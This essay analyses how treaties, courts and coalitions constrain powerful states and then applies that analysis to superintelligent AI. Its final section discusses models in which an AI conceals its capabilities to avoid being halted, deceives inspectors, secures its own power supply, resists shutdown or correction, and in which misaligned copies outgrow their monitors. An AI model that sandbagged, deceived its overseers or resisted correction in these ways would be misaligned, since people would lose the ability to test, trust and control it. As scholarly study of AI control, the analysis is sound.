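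Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had backed the Crown while it broke the power of their rivals, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories, and leaders of both parties joined to replace him. The Declaration of Rights then listed acts that both parties regarded as violations, which would have made it harder for a later king to set one against the other. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery.

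Levinson had already asked in *Parchment and Politics* why a popular president would keep to constitutional limits. A reviewer on the law website Jotwell objected that his answer shows why constitutions are unnecessary, not why they work. Realists object to treaties in a similar way. The reply, as in the repeated game between states, is that a written rule can matter by letting each group know what the other will resist.

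### Treaties as weapons for people inside the state

Levinson compares the state to a dangerous technology, such as nuclear power or artificial intelligence. People can restrict how it is used, influence who controls it, or limit how powerful it becomes. Treaties mostly restrict how the state is used, but they can also help people who already have some influence over the government.

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai argues in *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007) that a government's compliance depends on how much the domestic groups that want it to comply can affect its hold on office, and on how well they can see what it is doing. An international body with no power to punish a government can therefore still matter by giving information to voters who can.

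Beth Simmons, whose study of IMF members was disputed by von Stein, turned to human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Foreign governments have little reason to enforce these treaties, because a state that mistreats its own citizens usually does no direct harm to other countries. Simmons argued that ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers a claim to take to court, and gives campaigners a promise to organise around. She compared countries' records on issues such as fair trials, torture and girls' education with the treaties they had ratified. To reduce selection effects, she modelled why countries ratified, using factors such as the difficulty of their ratification procedures. She also used case studies, including one on Japan, to trace how people used the treaties.

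Simmons found modest improvements, mostly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of stable democracies already had most of the rights in the treaties, while citizens of stable autocracies could not safely demand them. This is discouraging for a theory of how treaties restrain the strongest states, since for most of the period the United States was a stable democracy and China a stable autocracy. Japan, a partial exception, passed an equal employment law in 1985 so that it could ratify the UN convention on women's rights, though at first the law only urged employers to treat women equally in hiring and promotion.

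The United States has deliberately limited enforcement through its own courts. When it ratified the main treaties on civil rights and torture, it declared that they would not be directly enforceable in American courts. Congress also barred private parties from suing under WTO rules.

### The ruling against emergency tariffs

Companies that wanted to stop President Trump's emergency tariffs had to rely on domestic law. In 2025 he imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which no earlier president had used for tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law, the rates reached 25 per cent on imports from Canada and Mexico and 145 per cent on some Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. The United States had promised other WTO members much lower tariffs on most goods, but it could have blocked any panel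 ruling against it by appealing.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that Trump then ended various tariffs imposed under the act. Lawsuits by a toy company and a wine importer had helped to end tariffs that the trade treaty had not stopped.

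The Court, however, ruled on whether Congress had given the president this power and did not enforce the treaty. It would have upheld the tariffs if the act had clearly allowed them, whatever the United States had promised abroad. In 2008 it had refused to make Texas follow the ICJ's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The tariff case is therefore strong evidence that a domestic institution can constrain a powerful government, but it is not evidence that the WTO did.

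The ruling was also slow and limited. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful in 2025 but left them in force while the case continued. After losing, Trump imposed new tariffs under a different law, which allows rates of up to 15 per cent for up to 150 days. His government had earlier told a court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The Supreme Court's ruling did not affect the laws he had used to tax steel, cars and many Chinese goods.

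Why the president obeyed still needs explaining, because the Court has no force of its own. Presidents have not always promised to obey. *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* notes that Richard Nixon's lawyer at first avoided saying whether Nixon would hand over the White House tapes if the Court ordered it, though Nixon eventually did. Goldsmith and Levinson suggest that a court can identify a breach for everyone at once, which is what the two groups in Weingast's model need. After the tariff ruling, customs officials, importers and members of Congress could each expect the others to treat the tariffs as unlawful.

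The Court may also have kept its authority by using it sparingly. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's sweeping 'Liberation Day' tariffs* (2026) called the decision a rare rebuke after a series of wins for Trump. He also gave up less by obeying than it seemed, because he had other ways to tax imports.

### Weaker states acting together

Weaker states can play the same role as the groups in Weingast's model. In the 2003 steel dispute, the EU threatened retaliation on behalf of fifteen countries, none of which had a market large enough to exert the same pressure alone.

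Most of America's trading partners did not act together against the tariffs of 2025. Britain, Japan and the EU negotiated separately and accepted higher tariffs than they had faced before. China retaliated and restricted exports of rare-earth minerals that American factories need. In May 2025 the United States cut its additional tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent. It was also under pressure from American importers and financial markets, so China's leverage was probably only part of the reason.

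Several proposals in 2026 aimed to give smaller countries more leverage of this kind. At Davos, Carney proposed linking the EU with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, to create a bloc of 1.5 billion people. He also wanted allied countries to form buyers' clubs for critical minerals to reduce their dependence on a few suppliers. *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order* (Ambos and Scheybani, 2026) argues that states with limited power need international law for reasons of realpolitik. That explains why such states would want rules, but a coalition still has to penalize a great power for breaking them.

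Other states cannot make a strong state obey just by agreeing that it is in the wrong. Most WTO members already agree that the United States should stop blocking Appellate Body appointments, but it loses almost nothing by refusing. If members tied their demand to something the United States wanted, they would also have to stop it from offering some of them better terms to abandon the joint demand.

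A strong state can break a coalition more easily when the coalition needs more of its potential members to take part. Suppose ten countries trade with a great power, and any six of them could together make a violation unprofitable. The great power then has to win over five to be safe. If the coalition needs all ten, winning over one is enough. One is also enough when a coalition can act only by consensus, as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) does. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in the group's history, because Cambodia, which received a lot of Chinese aid, would not let the text mention Scarborough Shoal.

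Majority voting makes a coalition harder to divide. Under a law the EU adopted in 2023, a qualified majority of governments can decide that a foreign country is using trade to coerce a member, and the EU can then retaliate as a bloc. One government friendly to that country can't block this, though a large enough minority can.

### Do these routes reach autocracies?

Both routes depend on people or states whose cooperation the strong state needs, and autocrats need cooperation too. Jia, Roland and Xie model an autocracy in which the outcome of a challenge to the ruler depends on whether elites and ordinary people side with the ruler. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) describes how traditional autocracies govern through privileged elites, some of whom move between provincial posts while others stay in their districts. A ruler who loses the trust of these elites may be unable to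 govern.

But elites mostly defend limits that protect them. A Chinese provincial official has little reason to resist Beijing for the sake of Filipino fishermen, and a citizen who objected could not expect an independent court to rule against the leadership. Treaties can still help one faction against another. Chinese reformers used the terms of WTO entry in 2001 to push through market reforms that some ministries and state companies opposed. The leadership had already decided to join, though, so the treaty helped the leadership overcome opponents more than it limited the leadership.

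Pressure from other states can reach autocracies more easily because it does not require independent courts or free elections. Russia needs foreign buyers and technology however it is governed. But an autocrat who controls the press and jails opponents can let citizens bear more of the hardship before they threaten his position. China would be even harder to pressure because of its large home market and its control of minerals that other countries need. A coalition against it would probably have to include some of the countries that profit most from trading with it.

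## What happens when power shifts or the strong state leaves?

The repeated game assumed that states' payoffs stay the same every year. But states grow at different rates, and one that accepts a deal while it is weak may want better terms once it is strong. This creates a commitment problem, because a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and aims and would prefer a deal.

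### Why a rising state's promise is hard to believe

In an invented example, two states have a prize worth 100 to divide today and another worth 100 to divide tomorrow. The winner of a war today gets both prizes, while the winner of a war tomorrow gets only the second. Each side loses 15 by fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 15, or 145. The rising state can expect 0.2 × 200 − 15, or 25. Both would do better if the declining state got 75 of each prize, which would give it 150 in total and the rising state 50.

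But tomorrow the rising state could get 0.8 × 100 − 15, or 65, by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 25 and would concede at most 35. Even if it also gave up all of today's prize, peace would be worth at most 135 to the declining state. That is 10 less than war, so the declining state attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for war. It breaks out when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the value of fighting for the rising state increases from 25 to 65, a shift of 40, but peace saves the two sides only 30. The difference is the missing 10. A slower shift would be less dangerous, as the table shows.

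| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | Value of war today | Most that peace can be worth | Extra cost needed on breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 145 | 165 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 145 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 145 | 135 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 145 | 125 | 20 |

Peace is also easier to keep when war would be more destructive. If each side would lose 20 instead of 15 by fighting, war and peace would both be worth 140 to the declining state, and it would have no reason to attack. This may be one way nuclear weapons make changes in the balance of power safer.

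An institution can preserve the peace in the original example if it adds at least 10 to what the rising state would lose by breaking the deal. Fighting tomorrow would then be worth only 55 to the rising state, so it could credibly promise to concede 45, which would bring the value of peace up to 145. A treaty that merely records the promise changes none of these numbers. The better information that Keohane and Martin stress doesn't change them either, because both sides already know everything relevant. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it grew surer of what he wanted.

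Ten is also only the minimum, because the rising state may not have to fight to get more. The declining state could expect only 5 from a war tomorrow, so it would give in to a demand for 95. If the deal entitles the rising state to 55, the penalty for making that demand has to be at least 40, so penalizing only the use of force would not be enough. This fits Fearon's view that declining states attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later more than they fear an invasion.

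Fearon uses the First World War as an illustration. German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it press harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

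A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to extract more concessions, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Repeated dealings may not supply the missing penalty for breaking the rules. Fearon compares states that could win by striking first to two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. A state that has already been defeated cannot punish its attacker by ending cooperation. Ikenberry's claim that rules can outlast the power behind them therefore depends on whether other members, or people inside the rising state, can penalize a later breach.

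States can instead limit the shift itself. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. An arms treaty could have a similar effect. In the table, keeping the declining state's chance of winning at 0.3 instead of 0.2 does as much for peace as a penalty of 10. A limit on the shift may also be easier to enforce, because the declining state is still strong when any cheating begins.

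### Does membership tame a rising power?

After the Cold War, the United States tried to give China and Russia more to lose by bringing them into international institutions. *The Outsiders* (Goddard 2022) explains the reasoning. Trade and investment would make both countries richer, membership would bring them status, and the more they depended on these benefits, the easier it would be to punish them for breaking the rules. American officials also hoped both would become more liberal at home.

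By 2000 China had joined more than fifty international organisations, and it entered the WTO in 2001. Russia joined the G8, a club of large economies, in 1998 and the WTO in 2012. Russia still invaded Georgia and Ukraine, and China still built its island bases. Goddard finds the same pattern in earlier centuries. Prussia was a core member of the Concert of Europe, the great powers' arrangement for managing disputes after 1815, when it began the wars that unified Germany. Japan was a League of Nations member in good standing when it invaded Manchuria. She also lists Nazi Germany, but Germany announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, before it had seized any territory.

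Goddard concludes that membership does not stop revisionists, states with the means and motive to overturn the existing order, but does shape their strategies. Under the theory she had set out in *Embedded Revisionism* (2018), a revisionist's strategy depends on its access to the main institutions and on brokerage, or how far it connects groups that otherwise have few ties.

| Revisionist's position | Expected strategy | Historical case |
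|---|---|---|
| Integrated: good access to the main institutions | Seek change through them | Russia in the 1820s |
| Bridging: good access and strong ties elsewhere | Use the rules to transform the order | Prussia in the 1860s |
| Isolated: poor access but partners of its own | Leave and build a separate order | The Soviet Union in the early Cold War |
| Rogue: few ties of either kind | Use force | Japan in the 1920s and 1930s |

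On this account, China can seek change without war because it has influence inside and outside American-led institutions. Russia was always a minor player in them, and Goddard describes its violence as a last resort.

If China would otherwise have used more force, its membership has constrained it. But four historical cases are little evidence of this, and a state's position in institutions partly reflects its strength and goals. China may have avoided war mainly because it was growing quickly and could wait. Prussia had good institutional access but still fought three wars in seven years.

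Goddard also argues that membership helps revisionists by giving them allies, leverage over trading partners and legitimacy. Membership can therefore make a commitment problem worse. If it makes the rising state richer, for example, the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow might be 0.2 instead of 0.3. Membership would then have to add 10 to what the rising state loses by breaking the deal, just to keep a peace that would have held without membership.

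The argument about China and the WTO is mostly about which of these effects was larger. Goddard quotes Ikenberry as saying in 2014 that China and Russia were at most "spoilers", too deeply integrated into the world economy to want to upend its rules. Mearsheimer wrote in 2021 that bringing China into international institutions may have been the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history, because the United States had actively helped a rival to rise. Goddard thinks that Ikenberry was too confident, but that critics like Mearsheimer overlook how institutions changed China's methods.

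Mearsheimer's charge also depends on what would have happened if China had stayed out of the WTO. China was already one of the world's fastest-growing economies in the mid-1990s, and the United States applied its normal tariff rates to Chinese goods, subject to renewal each year. WTO entry removed the risk of losing those rates and probably encouraged investment. Keeping China out would have slowed its growth somewhat, but it is hard to believe this would have prevented its rise.

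China's limits on rare-earth exports give a rough idea of how much WTO rules constrained it. China lost a WTO case over the limits in 2014 and lifted its quotas and duties the next year. In 2025 it restricted some of the same exports again, this time through licences. The commitment problem would lead us to expect a rising power to follow a rule while it is weaker and drop it later. But China was also retaliating against that year's American tariffs, so the new restrictions were partly reciprocity.

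### Why states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. The rate has not risen recently. They think withdrawal is usually a last attempt to renegotiate. States are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when they are losing power. Much like the declining state in Fearon's model, a state that is losing power expects to have less bargaining power later, so it has reason to press its demands now rather than wait, as a rising state can.

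About 90 per cent of threats to leave an international institution are not carried out, in some cases because the threat wins concessions. In 2018 President Trump said the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which regulates what national postal services pay each other. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and the United States stayed. In other cases a government may have been bluffing, or may have decided that it would lose too much by leaving. Only this last reason for staying would be evidence of constraint, and the 90 per cent figure does not separate it from the others.

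About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in the 1980s and went back in 2003, partly because UNESCO had reformed its budget and hiring and partly to win support for the war in Iraq. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, when it was worried about China's influence there. Even a very powerful state may need an organisation it has left, though UNESCO had also moved towards American demands.

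*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that when a state leaves an international organization, its political risk ratings and investor confidence tend to worsen, other states become less likely to sign treaties with it, and it has less chance of winning a temporary seat on the Security Council. Material losses are limited on average. Some of these states may have been becoming riskier partners anyway. The effects are also probably weaker for a great power, and the United States, China and Russia already have permanent seats on the Security Council.

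When a powerful state leaves, others become more likely to follow. Eight countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the five years after Britain's exit in 2012, though they may simply have shared its complaints. A powerful state can also encourage exits from a body it never joined. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) links several states' departures to American pressure.

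### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. According to ASIL, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the bodies as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests and sovereignty.

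The number makes the break look larger than it is. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only a handful of them on the list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Some of the UN bodies listed, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up. For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes.

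The most important treaty on the list is the UN climate convention of 1992. The United States is the only country ever to announce that it is leaving, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It gave formal notice on 27 February, and its exit takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States had already given notice to leave a separate treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) shows.

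By late 2026 the American withdrawals, both from the list and outside it, had reached different stages.

| Institution | Among the 66? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | No | Left |
| Paris Agreement | No | Left on 27 January 2026 |
| Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law | Yes | Left in January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Yes | Exit due on 27 February 2027 |
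| UNESCO | No | Exit due on 31 December 2026 |
| Group of States against Corruption | No | Gave notice in September 2026 |

ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that the US government was considering further exits. The government had also tried to cut funding. According to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, the United States budgeted $4 billion for 74 international organisations in 2024 and requested $1 billion for 25 of them in 2026, although it expected to add more after its review.

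Some of these exits may not last. The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate summit in November 2026, for the second year in a row. But Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that some people involved in the talks hope it will return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

### Does leaving show that the rules never bound?

A government has reason to stay in an institution as long as the burden of the rules is smaller than the value of membership plus any further harm from leaving. If membership is worth 5 and the further harm is 3, the rules can make the state give up at most 8. An institution can therefore constrain a state less when leaving is easy.

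But a state may leave an institution because the rules are burdensome or because membership is worth little to it. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s mainly to save money. Leaving therefore doesn't prove that the institution had constrained the state, or that it never could.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than those without it, which suggests that most exits are not escapes from binding rules. But states that dislike tough enforcement may never join, and a powerful member can often avoid enforcement without leaving, as the United States did by disabling the WTO's appeal court.

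There is little sign that the United States was escaping a constraint by leaving most of the 66 bodies. One of them, a study group on lead and zinc, cannot order it to do anything. Even the climate convention demanded little of it on emissions. Just Security notes that the convention's aim of returning rich countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 was not legally binding because the United States had insisted that it not be. The American government also abandoned its efforts to cut emissions before its withdrawal could take effect.

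Better evidence comes from what a state does once it is free of the rule. Japan left the International Whaling Commission after years of failing to overturn the commission's ban on commercial whaling. It resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019, which suggests the ban had constrained it. But leaving did not simply give Japan more freedom, because it also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had relied on an exception for scientific research.

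The INF Treaty on American and Soviet missiles is a clearer case involving a great power. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It accused Russia of cheating and pointed to the missiles of China, which had never joined. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. It must have been preparing for that test while still a member, so the treaty had probably delayed such tests, at least towards the end. It is much less clear whether the United States would have wanted such missiles in the 1990s, when it faced no comparable rival.

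## Would a far more capable AI keep rules because it gains from dealing with humans?

Strong states keep many rules because they want something from weaker ones, such as votes, bases, troops or markets. Some economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies hope that an AI far more capable than humans would likewise keep its agreements, because it would gain more by dealing with humans than by robbing or ignoring them. Humans would then not have to overpower the AI or give it the right goals.

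### Contracts in place of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026) turn this hope into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have goals that differ from humans'. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer can shut it down or retrain it at will, and has good reason to if the system spends computing power on its own goals. This gives the system a reason to stop humans from ever doing so. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which "attack" includes both violence and shutting the AI down.

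| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves humans alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose. A promise not to fight would not help either, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to sue and there might be no court.

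Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that many years of such trade would be worth far more than anything either side could seize now.

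In the paper's table, an AI gains 2,000 by attacking humans who leave it alone, so it does better by keeping the peace only if it expects to gain more than that from future trade. Even then, an AI that expects humans to attack would do better to attack too. Legal rights could also help by giving both sides reason to expect peace, much as institutions do in the repeated game between states.

The proposal covers what Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful systems, a wide range around human ability. They deliberately leave out systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". They do not put every superintelligent AI in that group. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to do some of the work, because its own time was worth more on other tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it may keep trade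 going for a long time.

### Would a patient AI plunder?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers a harder case, an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources that humans own, and is too strong to punish. He borrows Mancur Olson's argument that a secure autocrat takes less from his subjects than a passing bandit would. The autocrat expects to still be there next year, and if he takes everything people produce, they will have little reason to work and he will have little to take.

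Suppose humans produce 100 a year of something the AI wants. If it takes everything, they lose the incentive to produce, and it gets only 10 a year after that. If it takes 40 a year, they keep producing 100. Taking everything therefore gives it 60 more in the first year but 30 less in every later year. It prefers to take 40 if its discount factor, *δ*, is at least (100 − 40) / (100 − 10), or about 0.67. This is the same formula as the repeated-game threshold. Henry Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient, and he warns that building AIs to care only about the near future could backfire.

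He adds that if several powerful AIs compete, humans can protect themselves by moving to the one that takes least. Even an AI that deals with humans only once cannot steal goods they have not made yet, so humans can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. He takes this strategy from research on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is also impatient.

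The argument also holds only if the AI wants what humans make. In the example, plunder is unattractive because the AI gets only 10 a year afterwards. If it could run the mines and farms itself and get 35 a year, the required *δ* would rise to about 0.92. At 40 or more, no amount of patience would protect humans. A patient AI would also have more reason to invest in replacing them. Henry Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but could do great damage as a side effect. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop, but doesn't explain what they could offer it.

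His standard for success is also low. He accepts that the AI might enslave humans, and argues that it would then keep them fed, healthy and educated if that made them more productive. Humanity could avoid catastrophe by this standard and still be much worse off than today.

### How much humans must add

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models when humans would stay at least as well off as before AI. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose the AI could produce 100 of whatever it wants if it had the whole unit and full human cooperation. The answer then depends on four quantities.

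- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human cooperation.
- *γ* is the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the same 100.
- *x*ₕ is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI. It can be well below 1, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, resources that become four times as productive give an *x*ₕ of 0.25.
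- A threshold share, here 0.05, sustains human labour and infrastructure. Below it, the AI loses human cooperation.

If bargaining fails, the AI gets 100(*θ* − *γ*), which is its outside option. If it leaves humans a share *x* above the threshold, it gets 100(1 − *x*). An AI that cares nothing for humans agrees only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ* − *γ*, so it will leave them less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Humans can therefore stay above their old level only if

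*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

| Independence (*θ*) | Cost humans can impose (*γ*) | AI's output if bargaining fails | Limit on the share it would leave humans | Can humans get more than 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.3 | Yes |

At an independence of 0.6, the AI could leave humans 0.3 and produce 70, which is better than the 60 it would get alone. At 0.8 it gets 80 alone, and leaving humans even 0.25 would reduce that by 5. A threat worth 0.1 makes a deal possible again, because the AI could leave humans 0.27 and produce 73, more than the 70 it would have after a conflict. But it would produce 80 if there were no humans, so it would gain by finding a way to disarm them. Once the AI is fully independent, humans rely on the threat alone, and *γ* has to exceed 0.25 for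 a deal to be possible.

The AI's overall capability does not appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as productive also loses ten times as much without human help, as long as its independence stays the same. But greater capability can weaken the threat if the damage humans can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. If humans can destroy 30 when the AI's potential output is 100, *γ* is 0.3. If that output grows to 1,000 and the damage they can do grows only to 100, *γ* falls to 0.1. Humans would keep more leverage if they could interrupt production, for example by cutting power to every data centre, because the damage would then grow with the AI's output. An AI that foresaw this would have good reason to secure its own power supply.

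### Who gets the gains

Even when the condition holds, humans may not get the share they need. Mohseni shows that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans only what they would have if bargaining failed, or the threshold share if that was worth more to them. If independence is 0.6 and a breakdown would leave humans with half the welfare they had before AI, the AI could leave them about 0.1 of resources, although it would have accepted a deal that left them 0.3. The agreement would be peaceful and both sides would prefer it to a breakdown, but humans would have half their old welfare.

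Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values. The condition held in 62 per cent of them, but humans stayed above their old level even if the AI did not care about them in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Two familiar arguments for optimism also fall short in this model. Comparative advantage shows that humans add something, so *θ* is below 1, but they must add more than the share they need. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share only to 1 − *θ*, which falls to zero as AIs stop depending on humans.

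Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can buy from the cheapest, and none gets more than it would have if bargaining failed. Carney's middle powers face a similar problem when they negotiate separately with a dominant state. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's calculations, such a group, 5 per cent of humanity, stays above its old level without any care from the AI until independence passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent already need a good deal of care at 0.5 to stay above theirs. The gap comes from his assumption that the larger group has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown, which seems likely if many of its members can do the same work.

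### Promises, tests and less caring rivals

Humans might see their leverage disappearing and halt AI development while they still could. Suppose today's deal gives humans 30 and the AI 70. A more capable successor could produce 1,000, and both sides would be better off if humans got 40 of it. But humans expect the successor, once independent, to give them only 10, so they halt development and both sides lose the possible gain. The same commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack.

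A binding promise of 40 would solve the problem, but it would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni recommends setting up such commitments early, because later ones would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

Alignment, the weight an AI gives to what humans want, can also solve the problem, but a moderate amount may make it worse. Mohseni measures alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. In his numerical example, humans halt even though a better deal was possible in 65 per cent of cases at an alignment of 0, in 86 per cent at 0.8, and in none at 0.998 or above. A moderately aligned AI gives humans a better deal today, so they have more to lose by continuing. The model treats humans as a single party that can stop, but in practice a company or government that halted alone might only let a rival take the lead.

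Humans would also have to know when to halt. If they shut down any AI that looks highly capable, such an AI has a reason to look weak. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 10 to it and that tests expose concealment 40 per cent of the time. Concealment then gains it 6 on average, so it will hide its abilities if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 6. A low score would therefore not prove that an AI was weak. An aligned AI that values continuing has the same incentive, so concealment would not prove that an AI was hostile.

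Keohane and Martin expected institutions to help by revealing what rivals were doing. But inspecting an AI gives it a reason to deceive, because the inspection may lead to a shutdown. Mohseni therefore advises against making a halt depend on capability alone. His result also assumes that even an aligned AI would deceive people to avoid being halted, which would not be true of an AI that cared enough about honesty or accepted being halted.

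Developers may run many versions of an AI, and those that care most about humans may not spread fastest. Suppose an aligned version leaves humans 25 per cent of its resources, a misaligned one keeps everything, and each multiplies in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch a misaligned version 40 per cent of the time and remove half its resources, it loses 20 per cent on average. Misaligned versions then take over, because they lose less than the aligned version gives away. Raising the detection rate to 80 per cent increases their average loss to 40 per cent, and they die out.

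The second case becomes fragile if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because fewer monitors do their job as misaligned versions spread. With these numbers, misaligned versions die out if they start below 37.5 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni concludes that monitors should come from outside the population they watch.

This result assumes that versions that keep more resources grow more. Developers now decide which models to copy and which to retire, so the process is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. Mohseni also counts retirement by developers and the loss of customers as sanctions, so the result is less alarming as long as people still make those decisions and can tell the versions apart.

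### Will AI stop needing humans?

Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will become independent as it becomes more capable. Humans still have leverage because they own the computers that AI runs on. They would lose that leverage if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case *θ* would never reach 1.

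Humans may also need a smaller share as AI makes resources more productive. If *x*ₕ fell to 0.02 and the threshold were lower still, a deal would be possible until independence reached 0.98. At full independence, no deal would be possible without a threat, because an AI that did not care about humans would lose by leaving them any resources at all. The United States became far richer in the twentieth century and could easily have fed its horses and mules, but most of them disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

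### Would it want what humans have?

If humans become very cheap to support, an AI might need to care about them only a little. Mohseni calculates how much alignment would be enough when the AI is fully independent and has nearly all the bargaining power:

*α* = *κ* / (*κ* + *u*)

*κ* is the value to the AI of one more unit of resources, and *u* is the value of one more unit to humans when they have the share that restores their old welfare. When that share is 0.25, *u* is about 1.5 in his formula. The required alignment, *α*, is then about 0.4 if *κ* is 1, about 0.87 if *κ* is 10, and about 0.99 if *κ* is 100. These figures depend on the units, but the required *α* approaches 1 as *κ* grows relative to *u*.

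Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, which supports part of the premise but doesn't show that an AI's use for more resources would grow faster than humans' needs fall. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something could be safe with much less alignment. But even an AI with a limited goal has some reason to resist correction, so it would still need some alignment if humans want to keep the ability to correct it.

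Matthew Barnett, who supports giving AIs legal rights, doubts that an independent AI would bother to harm humans. In the discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that as humans lose influence they become easier to harm, but harming them also becomes "less important". He points out that hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. He accepts that people often destroy wild animals' habitat without meaning to harm them, but he thinks humans would fare better because they can negotiate and organise, and might enhance their own abilities. He adds that AIs might adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

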